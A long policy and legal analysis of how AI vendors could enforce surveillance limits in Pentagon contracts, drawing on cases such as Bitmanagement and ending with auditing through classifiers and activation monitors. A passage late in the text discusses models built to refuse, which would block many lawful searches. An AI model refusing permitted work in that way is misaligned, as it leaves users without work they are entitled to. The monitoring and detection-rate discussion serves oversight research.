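Unless the full court changes the result, good faith does not protect a vendor under section 4713. The majority's reading resembles the strict liability in OFAC's civil cases, since the government has to show what the vendor does and may do, but not a bad motive. A vendor enforcing a contract limit that depends on intent, however, has to prove the government's intent. If OpenAI accused the Pentagon of breaking its March clause, it would have to prove what an official intended, while the Pentagon would not have to prove that OpenAI meant any harm if it excluded the company for enforcing the clause.

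The danger depends on how the limits are enforced. A model trained to refuse certain requests fits the majority's reading most closely, and cutting off an agency's access would also "deny" it the product in the ordinary sense. A lawsuit for breach of contract is harder to describe as manipulation because it leaves the model running. But the vendor can sue only after the forbidden search has happened, and only with evidence of it.

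A vendor's own records rarely show why an official ran a search, so a vendor enforcing a ban that depends on intent has to ask, which is also risky. The Pentagon treated one executive's question as a reason for distrust, even though Amodei had told it that the company had no objection, and the D.C. Circuit counted the episode in the department's favor. Sales teams that have read the opinion will hesitate to ask what a search was for.

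The ruling has limits. The court relied on built-in restrictions, past refusals and the operation dispute together, so a vendor whose only limit is a written clause could argue that its case is different. To exclude a vendor, the department must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government has conceded that it cannot forbid contractors all dealings with a vendor, so an excluded company can still sell to them for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

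OpenAI faces less immediate danger than Anthropic did, partly because its clause is hard to enforce. But it claims "full discretion" over the technical safeguards around its model, and safeguards that block a lawful request resemble what the D.C. Circuit described in Claude. If the Pentagon found them unreasonable, OpenAI could not rely on having added them in good faith.

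## Bitmanagement v. United States and what a vendor can win in court

Suing the government for breach of contract may be safer for a vendor than cutting off the government's access, but the vendor can win very little in court. The best guide is Bitmanagement v. United States, in which a small German company had to police the US Navy's use of its graphics software, much as an AI vendor would have to police the Pentagon's use of its models.

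### The Navy's 429,000 copies

Bitmanagement Software makes BS Contact Geo, a program that displays terrain and buildings in 3D. The Navy wanted it for a system that lets engineers view naval bases in virtual reality. Between 2006 and 2012, the Navy bought 119 single-computer licenses through a reseller. Navy staff found these awkward to manage, so the Navy, Bitmanagement and the reseller agreed on a "floating" license. The Navy could install the program widely as long as Flexera, a tracking program, capped the number of people using it at once. The tracking would also show the Navy how many more licenses it needed to buy.

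In July 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its network, eventually on more than 429,000 computers. Flexera never tracked the browser plug-in, one of the program's two parts, and the Navy bought no more copies. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. The trial judge ruled for the Navy, finding an implied license because Bitmanagement's emails showed that it had known about the mass installation and encouraged it.

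Bitmanagement appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), Judge Kathleen O'Malley accepted that the Navy had an implied license but held that it had not met the license's terms. Her reasoning depended on the difference between a covenant and a condition. A covenant is a promise, and a customer who breaks one still has a license but owes damages for breach of contract. A condition limits the license itself, so a customer who copies software without meeting it has no permission and infringes the copyright.

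Courts usually treat a license term as a covenant unless the parties clearly meant it as a condition. O'Malley found that tracking was a condition because nothing else could explain why a company would let the Navy copy its product for free. The government objected that Bitmanagement had supplied software that Flexera could not track. She replied that only the Navy could check whether Flexera could track it, and that if the condition was impossible to meet, the Navy could not lawfully have made the copies.

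Bitmanagement did not have to prove anything about the Navy's intent. The Navy lost even though the government's lawyer told the judges that both sides had been mistaken about whether the two programs were compatible. If the license had forbidden only "intentional" untracked copying, that mistake would have been a good defense.

### What the copies were worth

Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. It won $154,400, about 0.2% of that. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

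The statute that lets copyright owners sue the government entitles them to "reasonable and entire compensation". To calculate it, the trial judge imagined the license the two sides would have negotiated in 2013. Bitmanagement was in poor financial condition and the Navy was one of its most important customers, so the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position. The judge concluded that the Navy would have paid for the people who used the program, not for every computer that held a copy. Under that approach, it would have bought 597 single-user licenses at $200 each and 100 floating licenses at $350 each.

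The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, and those covered only use with its virtual-reality system. For the missing year, the judge assumed 224 users, the higher of the two known totals. Because Bitmanagement had offered no estimate, the gaps in the Navy's records added little to the damages.

A more recent case shows how little deliberate wrongdoing adds to an award. 4DD Holdings licensed its data-sharing software, TETRA, to the Defense Department in 2013. According to the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), the software could detect unauthorized copying, but using that feature posed security risks to government networks, so the government monitored its own compliance. Its contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies. When 4DD complained, the two sides agreed that the government had exceeded its license by 168 processor cores, and the government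 paid about $1.7 million. During those talks, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at a government test center. The trial judge later put the excess at 290,334 cores.

The Court of Federal Claims' *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* describes officials who "tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence and misrepresenting their actions". The judge ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions and drew inferences against the government, but awarded 4DD $12.7 million of the more than $5 billion it had sought. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit vacated part of that award. It let 4DD argue again for a higher price, because the trial judge had wrongly assumed that the parties could foresee the project's cancellation. It also removed $150,000 that matched the Copyright Act's maximum for willful infringement. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award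 Against Government* (2026) traces this removal to eminent domain, the origin of the statute that permits such suits against the government. Under that principle, it explains, the government owes compensation for what it takes but no penalty. Lyskawa (2026), in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*, reported in September that 4DD had asked the full court to reconsider.

A software company can therefore win against the government without proving intent. Proving intent does not increase the damages, although it does increase the penalty in sanctions cases.

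### What would change for an AI usage clause

An AI vendor might not be able to use Bitmanagement's copyright theory. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that violating a license condition infringes copyright only if the condition relates to a right that copyright protects, such as copying. OpenAI runs its classified service from the cloud, so an analyst who sends a forbidden request does not copy the model. OpenAI would probably have to sue for breach of contract instead.

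A claim for breach of contract requires a contract with the agency. Bitmanagement had none because the Navy had bought everything through a reseller, but it could still sue for copyright infringement. A developer whose model reaches an agency through a cloud company could have neither claim.

A vendor that wins a contract claim would ordinarily get money, not an order to stop the breach. Federal courts generally do not order the government to keep its contracts, and Congress has sent most contract claims to the Court of Federal Claims or to agency boards of contract appeals. Judge Lin could block the measures against Anthropic because the company argued that they violated statutes and the Constitution, not that the Pentagon had broken a contract. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a vendor must first submit its claim to the agency's contracting officer. It can also ask for an interpretation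 of a contract term, so a court might rule on what "intentionally" means without awarding money.

Damages for a forbidden search would be hard to calculate. Suppose the analyst looking for a foreign courier runs the phone records of 200,000 Americans through the model. The agency has already paid the usage fee, which may be a few dollars. The vendor has lost no sale, and a court would probably consider harm to its reputation too speculative to compensate. In a copyright case, a judge could base damages on what the vendor would have charged for permission to track Americans, but a vendor that says it would never have sold that permission has no price to offer as evidence, so it could win and receive only a token sum.

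The government accepts a standard software license only to the extent that it is consistent with federal law, so a clause that sends disputes to a California court or promises the vendor an injunction would probably have no effect.

Congress lets the Pentagon use "other transaction" agreements for research and prototypes outside most procurement regulations, and the department announced OpenAI's 2025 prototype award as one. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they preferred flexible, negotiated contracts. Bowne recommends that the Pentagon use other transactions to attract them. In such an agreement, a vendor could negotiate its own procedure for disputes, including a right to suspend service. But the Contract Disputes Act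 generally does not cover these agreements, and courts have more often considered whether losing bidders can challenge them than what a party can recover after a breach. A vendor that leaves remedies out of the agreement could spend its first year of litigation arguing over which court has jurisdiction.

### The presumption that officials act in good faith

Government lawyers would probably also invoke the presumption that public officials act in good faith. In *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002), a security guard company said an Energy Department official had threatened it into giving up claims for extra payment. The Federal Circuit held that a contractor needs clear and convincing evidence to prove that an official acted in bad faith, and that the company president's affidavit was not enough. Earlier cases had demanded "well-nigh irrefragable proof", and often proof that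 the official specifically intended to injure the contractor.

Later decisions narrowed the rule. In *Tecom v. United States* (2005), the Court of Federal Claims concluded that the higher standard of proof applies only to accusations that an official committed fraud or something close to a crime, not to every claim that the government failed to cooperate. In *Metcalf Construction v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that a contractor can show a breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing without proving that officials singled it out.

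A vendor claiming "intentional" surveillance would argue that it is not alleging bad faith, because an official can deliberately track an American he sincerely believes is a spy without wishing the vendor any harm. On that view, the vendor need only show that intentional tracking was more likely than not. The government's best reply is that some unauthorized electronic surveillance is a crime when an official does it intentionally. The vendor would then be accusing the official of something close to a crime, and Wolski thought the higher standard should apply to such accusations.

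If the judge agreed with the government, the word "intentionally" would give the vendor another fact to prove and raise the standard of proof for that fact. A search log that fits a hunt for couriers about as well as surveillance of Americans would fall well short of that standard. Bitmanagement never faced this problem, because a failure to run Flexera does not imply that anyone was dishonest.

### When state secrets end the case

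A vendor with good evidence might be unable to use it in court. In 1991 the Navy canceled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, and blamed the contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, for falling behind. The contractors replied that the government had withheld stealth technology they needed. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security, and the courts found they could not decide whether the contractors' defense was true.

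In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the government wanted about $1.35 billion back from contractors who had earlier won an award of $1.2 billion. A unanimous Supreme Court awarded neither side any money, leaving both where they had stood on the day the suit was filed. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that companies and agencies that sign contracts involving state secrets know that secrecy may prevent a court from settling their disputes.

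On a classified network, the tasking order, the target's name and the reason for a search would all probably be secret. If the vendor sued over surveillance, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, and the court might have to dismiss the claim, leaving the vendor with the fees it had received and the agency with the search results. A claim that the agency missed a deadline for a usage report would have a better chance, since a judge could decide it without learning whom the analyst was looking for.

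### Ending the contract

Termination, the remedy OpenAI named, looks stronger because a lawsuit offers so little. OpenAI's comparison with "any contract" is roughly right for ordinary commercial contracts, where a serious breach by one side usually releases the other. But the standard disputes clause in federal procurement contracts requires the contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. GSA's terms for commercial software have long gone further, requiring a vendor that believes an agency is in breach to keep performing while it pursues a claim.

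If a vendor cuts off service anyway and cannot prove that the surveillance was intentional, the government could charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement, and the termination could count against it in later competitions. The agency can usually end a procurement contract for its own convenience without taking these risks. OpenAI may have negotiated a clear right to terminate, particularly if its agreement is an other transaction, but it has not published one.

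### Who else could enforce the limit

Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can read records that a vendor cannot. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified files and interview the analyst, and can open an inquiry without a contract claim. But an inspector general can only report, recommend changes and refer possible crimes to prosecutors. The secretary of defense can also stop an inquiry on national security grounds, but must inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

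Congress can cut off money, and its committees can demand documents and testimony. They could ask an official under oath what a search was for, but the answer may be false, as James Clapper's was to Senator Wyden in 2013.

The people under surveillance have the most at stake, but they are the least likely to know they are being watched. They did not sign the contract, and courts are reluctant to let members of the public enforce a government contract unless it clearly allows them to. If they sue under surveillance law, they have to show that the government watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers and activists because they could only speculate that the government would intercept their calls. An Islamic charity in Oregon had proof because the government had accidentally given it a classified document. It won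 in the trial court, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit threw out the award because Congress had not consented to such suits against the United States.

### Putting the limits in statute

Legislation could avoid some of these problems. An "any lawful use" clause follows the law as it changes, so a statutory ban on AI surveillance of Americans would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and no vendor would have to negotiate the restriction. Axios noted in April that without new laws, the companies' contracts could remain open to loopholes.

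Democratic senators began drafting limits soon after Anthropic's dispute became public, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). On March 17, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed restrictions in the same areas, and her proposal would have required senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". MeriTalk also describes a bill that would protect personnel who report AI misuse and let them report it anonymously.

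The sponsors hoped to attach their limits to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her provisions to be in the bill's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The Senate Armed Services Committee included AI rules in the draft it finished on June 10, but they largely followed a different Democratic bill, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

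The committee's draft was much more detailed about weapons. It would require systems to let operators intervene, keep records of target selection data and logic, and comply with the law of armed conflict. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also write into law the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum in June had told the Pentagon to update within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal. Enacting the draft would settle part of the argument over whether OpenAI's weapons clause follows later changes in policy.

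The committee approved the bill 18–9. Slotkin voted no, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the war in Iran, even though it included what her office called the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use". By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers have to agree on one text before it goes to the president, so the weapons rules could still change or disappear. Unless negotiators add firmer limits on surveillance, vendors will have to keep relying on their contracts to limit the searches that worried OpenAI's critics.

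## What the cases have in common and what they imply for drafting

A vendor that has to rely on its contract can look at who has enforced limits on use before and what evidence they used. In the first four cases below, a government polices private firms or people, while in the other five the restricted party is a government.

| Case | Who is restricted | Who enforces | Mental state required | Evidence available | Sanction | Result |
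|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design company | BIS and Justice Department | Awareness of a high probability; willfulness for the crime | Subpoenaed emails and account records | About $140.6 million and two audits | Settlement and agreed guilty plea |
| Epsilon | Car-stereo wholesaler | OFAC | Reason to know | Subpoenaed records, public websites | $4.07 million penalty | $1.5 million settlement after a court faulted part of the case |
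| GVA Capital | Venture capital firm | OFAC | None for liability | Subpoenaed records, GVA's own court statements | $216 million penalty | Maximum penalty, no settlement |
| Supermicro servers | Company insiders and a contractor | Justice Department | Willfulness | Private messages, camera footage | Prison | One guilty plea, other charges untried |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | FBI | Justice Department and surveillance court | Intent for targeting; none for the test of whether a search was likely to find anything | Search logs, written justifications | Lost access, discipline, tighter rules | Reviewers found over 278,000 improper searches |
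| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Israeli defense ministry | Microsoft | None | Microsoft's business records, press reports | Disabled subscriptions | Unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere |
| Arms for Israel | Israeli military | State Department | Mostly none | Limited answers from Israel | Possible suspension of transfers | Transfers continued |
| Anthropic's two bans | Pentagon | Anthropic | None | No view of the Pentagon's prompts | None used | Pentagon excluded Anthropic; courts split |
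| Bitmanagement | US Navy | Bitmanagement | None | Installation counts, partial usage logs | Damages | $154,400 of $85.9 million sought |

No private party in the table enforced a use limit by proving what its customer knew or intended. Microsoft and Bitmanagement had some success against a government, but neither had to prove a mental state. The enforcers that established a mental state, against Cadence and in the Supermicro case, could issue subpoenas and threaten prosecution.

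Anthropic proved officials' motives to a judge, but it was defending itself against the government's sanctions, not enforcing its two bans. Even subpoenas don't guarantee success, as OFAC found in the Epsilon case.

Leaving the user's mental state out of a restriction does not by itself make it enforceable. The State Department had few facts and strong reasons not to find a breach of Israel's assurance, and Microsoft's first review found no violation of the terms it later enforced.

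Reviewers of the FBI's searches, by contrast, could find violations in the search logs. The statute bans only intentional targeting, but the reviewers applied a separate rule that did not depend on intent. A contract could likewise keep "intentionally" in one sentence and put an enforceable duty that does not depend on intent in another.

All nine cases became public, so they cannot show how often a vendor's private complaint works, and none of them tested a ban in an AI contract that depends on intent. They do support a modest drafting rule that a breach should depend on facts the vendor can obtain.

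### One search under five clauses

Suppose a Pentagon team wants to know who meets the staff of a foreign consulate in Chicago. It buys location records for 50,000 phones from a data broker, which says the phones belong to foreign visitors. Every day for two months, the team uses a vendor's AI model to search the records for phones that are repeatedly near the consulate's staff. The records also show where each phone is at night, and 30,000 of them are in the suburban homes of American families. On the first day of the second month, a data engineer emails this count to the team's supervisor, but the team continues the searches.

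| Clause | Month one | Month two | What the vendor has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans intentional surveillance of Americans | No breach | Arguable, but the agency has the better case | What the team was trying to do |
| Bans knowing surveillance | No breach unless someone noticed | Breach, if the supervisor's knowledge counts | Who knew what, and when |
| Bans it with knowledge or reason to know | Probably a breach | Breach | What a careful analyst would have seen |
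| Bans it outright | Breach | Breach | The searches and the count |
| Bans it outright, but protects errors that the agency reports and corrects | Breach, because nobody corrected it | Breach | The searches and the count |

The results assume that a court would call these searches "surveillance", which is far from certain.

Under the ban on intentional surveillance, the agency would say that its aim was the same in both months. The vendor would reply that the team was looking for anyone who met the diplomats, among people it now knew were mostly American. The email might be enough to prove a violation if a court treated nationality as a circumstance of the search, but not if it treated the tracking of Americans as a foreseen result.

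EFF, a digital rights group, notes that officials have for years called such surveillance incidental. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives an example close to the invented one. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

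A ban on knowing surveillance makes the email decisive, so supervisors have a reason to avoid such emails. A "reason to know" standard weakens that incentive because the agency is responsible for month one if a careful analyst would have looked at where the phones spent the night. The agency's best defense is the broker's description, and the strength of that defense depends on whether anyone asked the broker what the description was based on.

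Under an outright ban, the broker's description is irrelevant, and the vendor needs only the search log and the engineer's count to show a breach. But a search that picked up even one American's phone would also be a breach, and almost no search of commercial location data could avoid that.

The protected version has a precedent in federal health-privacy law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a hospital or insurer escapes a penalty if it shows that a violation was not due to willful neglect and that it corrected the problem within 30 days. The 30 days start when the organization knew of the violation, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a diligent analyst would have spotted the suburban homes in the first week, the team's 30 days ended early in month two. If nothing before the email revealed the problem, the team had until the end of that month. It never stopped,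 so it loses the protection for month one as well. If it had stopped and reported the count the day the email arrived, it could have claimed protection for all of month one, unless a diligent analyst would have spotted the problem more than 30 days earlier.

### Terms that change the result

The most important addition is a definition of "surveillance" based on what the user does with the model. Without one, the agency might win under all five clauses. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. In the example, the broker collected the data.

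Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who criticized OpenAI's wording, has written out the argument as a hostile government lawyer would make it. In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Carson points out that OpenAI's clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so the lawyer would give "surveillance" that act's narrow meaning. "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, the lawyer would add, so a single question about who visited a mosque in Tulsa is neither. A definition could answer those points:

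> "Surveillance" means using the system to find, follow or profile people from records about them, in one request or many, regardless of who collected the records or how the Department obtained them.

Under this wording, every daily search in both months is surveillance. The wording also avoids referring to the law, which would settle little here. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published why it thinks data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on this.

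Next, the contract can define knowledge in one of two ways already used in federal rules. The rule for companies that take federal subsidies to build chip factories, eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, uses the same high-probability test as the export rules. The U.S. Treasury Department's investment rule is broader because it also covers having reason to know. In month one, the narrower definition probably covers an analyst who noticed the suburban homes and kept quiet, but only the broader one makes the agency responsible if everyone failed to look.

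The definition should also state whose knowledge counts, which the export rules do not do, as Export Law Blog complained. In the example, the supervisor received the email, but the analysts ran the searches. Laperruque raises the related question of whether intelligence agencies could have other Pentagon offices run searches for them. The person running a search might then know almost nothing about the reason for it.

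> The Department knows a fact if anyone who requests, runs or supervises the search is aware of a high probability that it is true.

With that sentence, the ban on knowing surveillance clearly covers month two from the moment the supervisor reads the email. But the supervisor could deny having read it. GW Thompson Law asked the same about an exporter's unread tip. A notice term avoids the question by making delivery count:

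> Ten days after the responsible officer receives a written report that a data set consists largely of U.S. persons' records, the parties will treat the Department as knowing this and as intending any continued search of the data.

This term changes the result under the weakest clause, since the parties have agreed to treat searches after day ten of month two as intentional. It has to cover reports from inside the agency, because a vendor that cannot see the data would seldom know enough to write one. In the example, only the Pentagon's own engineer did any counting.

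The government has proposed something similar to protect vendors. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft made a contractor liable for the cost of removing a biased model only if it failed to fix the problem after specific written notice. The government also had to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the complaint. A vendor could propose the same procedure with the roles reversed.

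A vendor can prove that an agency breached a duty to log or report without proving what the agency intended. A contract might require the agency to record the purpose and data source of each search, and to tell the vendor within 30 days of learning that a search covered more than 1,000 Americans. The report need not name any target. The 1,000 threshold is arbitrary, and the parties would have to negotiate it. In the example, the agency would be in breach at the end of month two for failing to report, even if the court accepted its full account of its intentions.

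The Pentagon already has duties of this kind. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its autonomous weapons directive and to include an unclassified explanation. The act also orders it to develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, which could create a written record of a team's purpose before its first search. But the same provision requires assessments only for systems with at least 500 users a year, and a small intelligence team's tool could have fewer.

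Logs are of little use to a vendor that has no right to see them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's version of Claude had a safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The next section examines what a reviewer with access could learn from such records.

Shifting the burden of explanation helps most with month one under the "reason to know" standard. Ordinarily the vendor would have to prove what a careful analyst would have noticed in data the vendor has never seen. The contract could instead provide that once a search has covered more than 1,000 Americans, the agency must show that it took reasonable steps to exclude them. The team would have to produce any questions it asked the broker. Burden-shifting is familiar in procurement, but Congress may soon use it against suppliers. The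 Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its defense bill lists a provision that would make contractors justify their restrictions on technical data.

An agency can respond to this burden with paperwork written to satisfy it, as Epsilon may have done with its emails about a Dubai shop. It can also say that the explanation is classified. The drafter needs to decide in advance what happens then, perhaps a right to suspend that kind of search until a cleared reviewer has seen the explanation. Otherwise a court could leave both sides where they were, as the Supreme Court did in the dispute over the Navy's canceled aircraft.

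Finally, the consequences can rise with fault, as fines do under the health-privacy rules. Before adjustment for inflation, the fines in the eCFR start at $100 for each violation, $1,000 for one with reasonable cause, and $10,000 for willful neglect corrected within 30 days. Since courts are reluctant to enforce contractual penalties, a vendor would use other steps. For month one, the team would delete the Americans' records and the results. For month two, the vendor could suspend location searches. It could end the contract if it proved that the team had set out to track Americans.

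Intent then matters only for the harshest remedy. A vendor can request the deletion without accusing anyone of lying, and an agency can agree to it without admitting to spying.

All of these terms belong in the negotiated contract. A careful definition on the vendor's website might have no effect, because GSA's clause can override the vendor's terms of service. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out this problem in the March draft.

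### The case for keeping the qualifier

Some reasons for banning only intentional surveillance are good. The team in month one may have been honest and even fairly careful. If the broker lied, an outright ban holds the agency responsible for the broker's lie. It also turns the engineer's count into evidence against the engineer's own employer, so colleagues might discourage the next engineer from counting. A ban on knowing surveillance has a similar drawback. Protection for errors that the agency reports deals with both, but only if officials trust the vendor not to publicize what they report.

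An agency that buys records from an app with users worldwide will get some data about Americans however carefully it chooses, and it may have a sound reason to buy the records. A threshold such as 1,000 people allows for this, but an office could evade it by splitting a large search into batches of 999. The word "intentionally" allows for unavoidable collection without setting a number, and an office can't evade it by dividing the work.

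Over-refusal is a harder problem. A vendor that negotiated an outright ban would be tempted to build it into the model. But the model usually cannot tell an American's phone from a visitor's, so it would have to refuse many lawful searches or let nearly everything through. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. That is sensible for a public product, but a targeting staff could not use a model that did the same. A filter that enforces a ban on intentional surveillance could look for clearer signs, such as a request for the movements of a named American journalist.

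There is also an objection of principle to stricter contracts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none, but also found it worrying that private companies make decisions in war that are ultimately the state's responsibility. A stricter contract gives the vendor more power over those decisions, even if the vendor uses it well.

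These arguments weigh more against building refusals into the model than against strict contract wording. A contract can forbid more than the filter blocks, and the parties can rely on reports and corrections for the rest. For example, the model could run every search for the Chicago team while a clause requires the team to report the 30,000 Americans.

The strongest practical argument is that the agency may refuse to sign anything stricter. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon was ready in its last talks with Anthropic to drop most uses of "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers considered an escape hatch. But it insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If this account is right, the Chicago search is close to what the Pentagon was unwilling to give up.

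The alternative to a weak ban could be no ban. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that current law allows the government to buy such data from brokers and does not restrict the use of AI to analyze it. On that view, an "any lawful use" clause with no added restrictions permits both months of the search and would also let the team look up the journalist. A ban on intentional surveillance at least forbids looking up the journalist. Even Carson thought OpenAI's new language was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith, because it goes beyond existing law.

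Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) defends the deal on different grounds, arguing that its true test will be the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI builds, not the contract language. But the wording affects what those safeguards may do. If the contract allows all lawful uses and a filter blocks a lawful search, the department can complain that the vendor is in breach. If the contract clearly bans such searches, the vendor can cite the ban in response.

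Vendors also have trouble refusing terms together. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic, so each negotiated without knowing what the other had been offered. OpenAI says the department plans to convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, which might be a place to agree on what "surveillance" means. Refusing a bad term may also become less risky. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a report from the July hearing, mentions language in a pending defense bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still respond to a refusal by buying from a competitor.

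A vendor that has to accept "intentionally" should therefore focus its bargaining on the definition of surveillance and the notice term. With both in the contract, the first month of the Chicago search would still be an honest mistake, but the second would become a breach ten days after the email arrived. An agency that wants the qualifier only to protect honest mistakes would lose nothing by agreeing. If it refuses, the vendor will know before signing that the agency wants to be free to continue such searches after learning whose phones they cover.

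## Auditing use when the question is what the user intended

A duty to log and report searches helps a vendor only if someone outside the team that ran them can read the logs. In government deployments, the vendor often cannot read them.

### What the vendor can see

In the Anthropic case, neither side disputed that the company could see little of how officials used Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not view officials' prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had only a tool that gave each prompt a risk score. The tool could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

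Anthropic had reason to stress these facts, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage Claude during an operation. Its answer was that it lacked the access, but this also meant it could not tell whether officials were respecting its two bans. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

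In March, thezvi had given a different account, writing that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis and that Anthropic engineers working with the government could monitor queries. The court's findings deserve more weight because they rest on evidence the government did not contest.

OpenAI describes a design that would let it see much more. It runs the model in the cloud, not on the department's own devices. It also runs the "safety stack" (the filters and other checks around the model) and updates its own classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are "in the loop". OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

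Outsiders cannot yet check that claim. OpenAI's announcement does not give the classifiers' error rates or explain who reads what they flag, or whether a flag ever leaves the classified network. A classifier built around the red line on "mass" surveillance could miss an official who looks up one American journalist, which the March clause forbids. The contract's "System Oversight" section might answer some of these questions, but the government blacked it out. In September a Justice Department lawyer promised The Intercept the correct version of the disputed document on "minimal refusal rates", but did not say when it would arrive.

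OpenAI's design also has a political drawback. A vendor that can update classifiers on a running system can change what the Pentagon gets from that system, which is the kind of control the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

### Ten million queries a month

If officials sent 10 million queries a month and 1,000 of them broke the rule, a vendor or auditor who could read everything would be looking for one violation in every 10,000 queries.

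If one query in 10,000 is a violation, an auditor who reads 3,000 queries at random has about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance that all 3,000 are innocent is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 queries, which would contain three violations on average.

A classifier narrows the search. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million queries are violations, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the innocent queries. It would flag 900 violations and 49,995 innocent queries, so under 2 percent of the flagged queries would be real violations.

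| What people read | Queries read | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Larger random sample | 30,000 | 3 |
| Every flagged query | about 50,900 | 900 |
| Random sample of flagged queries | 3,000 | 53 |

Reading every flag at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, a month's work for 27 people. But an auditor who read only 170 flags at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Learning that violations are happening therefore takes far less work than finding them all. One discovery can lead to others, because the auditor can pull the rest of that account's queries.

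In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used more than a million labeled chunks of AI agent activity to train a small classifier to recognize hacking from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. When set to flag at most 5 percent of innocent records, the classifier caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, 10 million queries could produce 500,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. Applying the study's rate to queries is only a rough comparison, because the researchers scored chunks and whole records of agent activity, not single queries. A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hacking.

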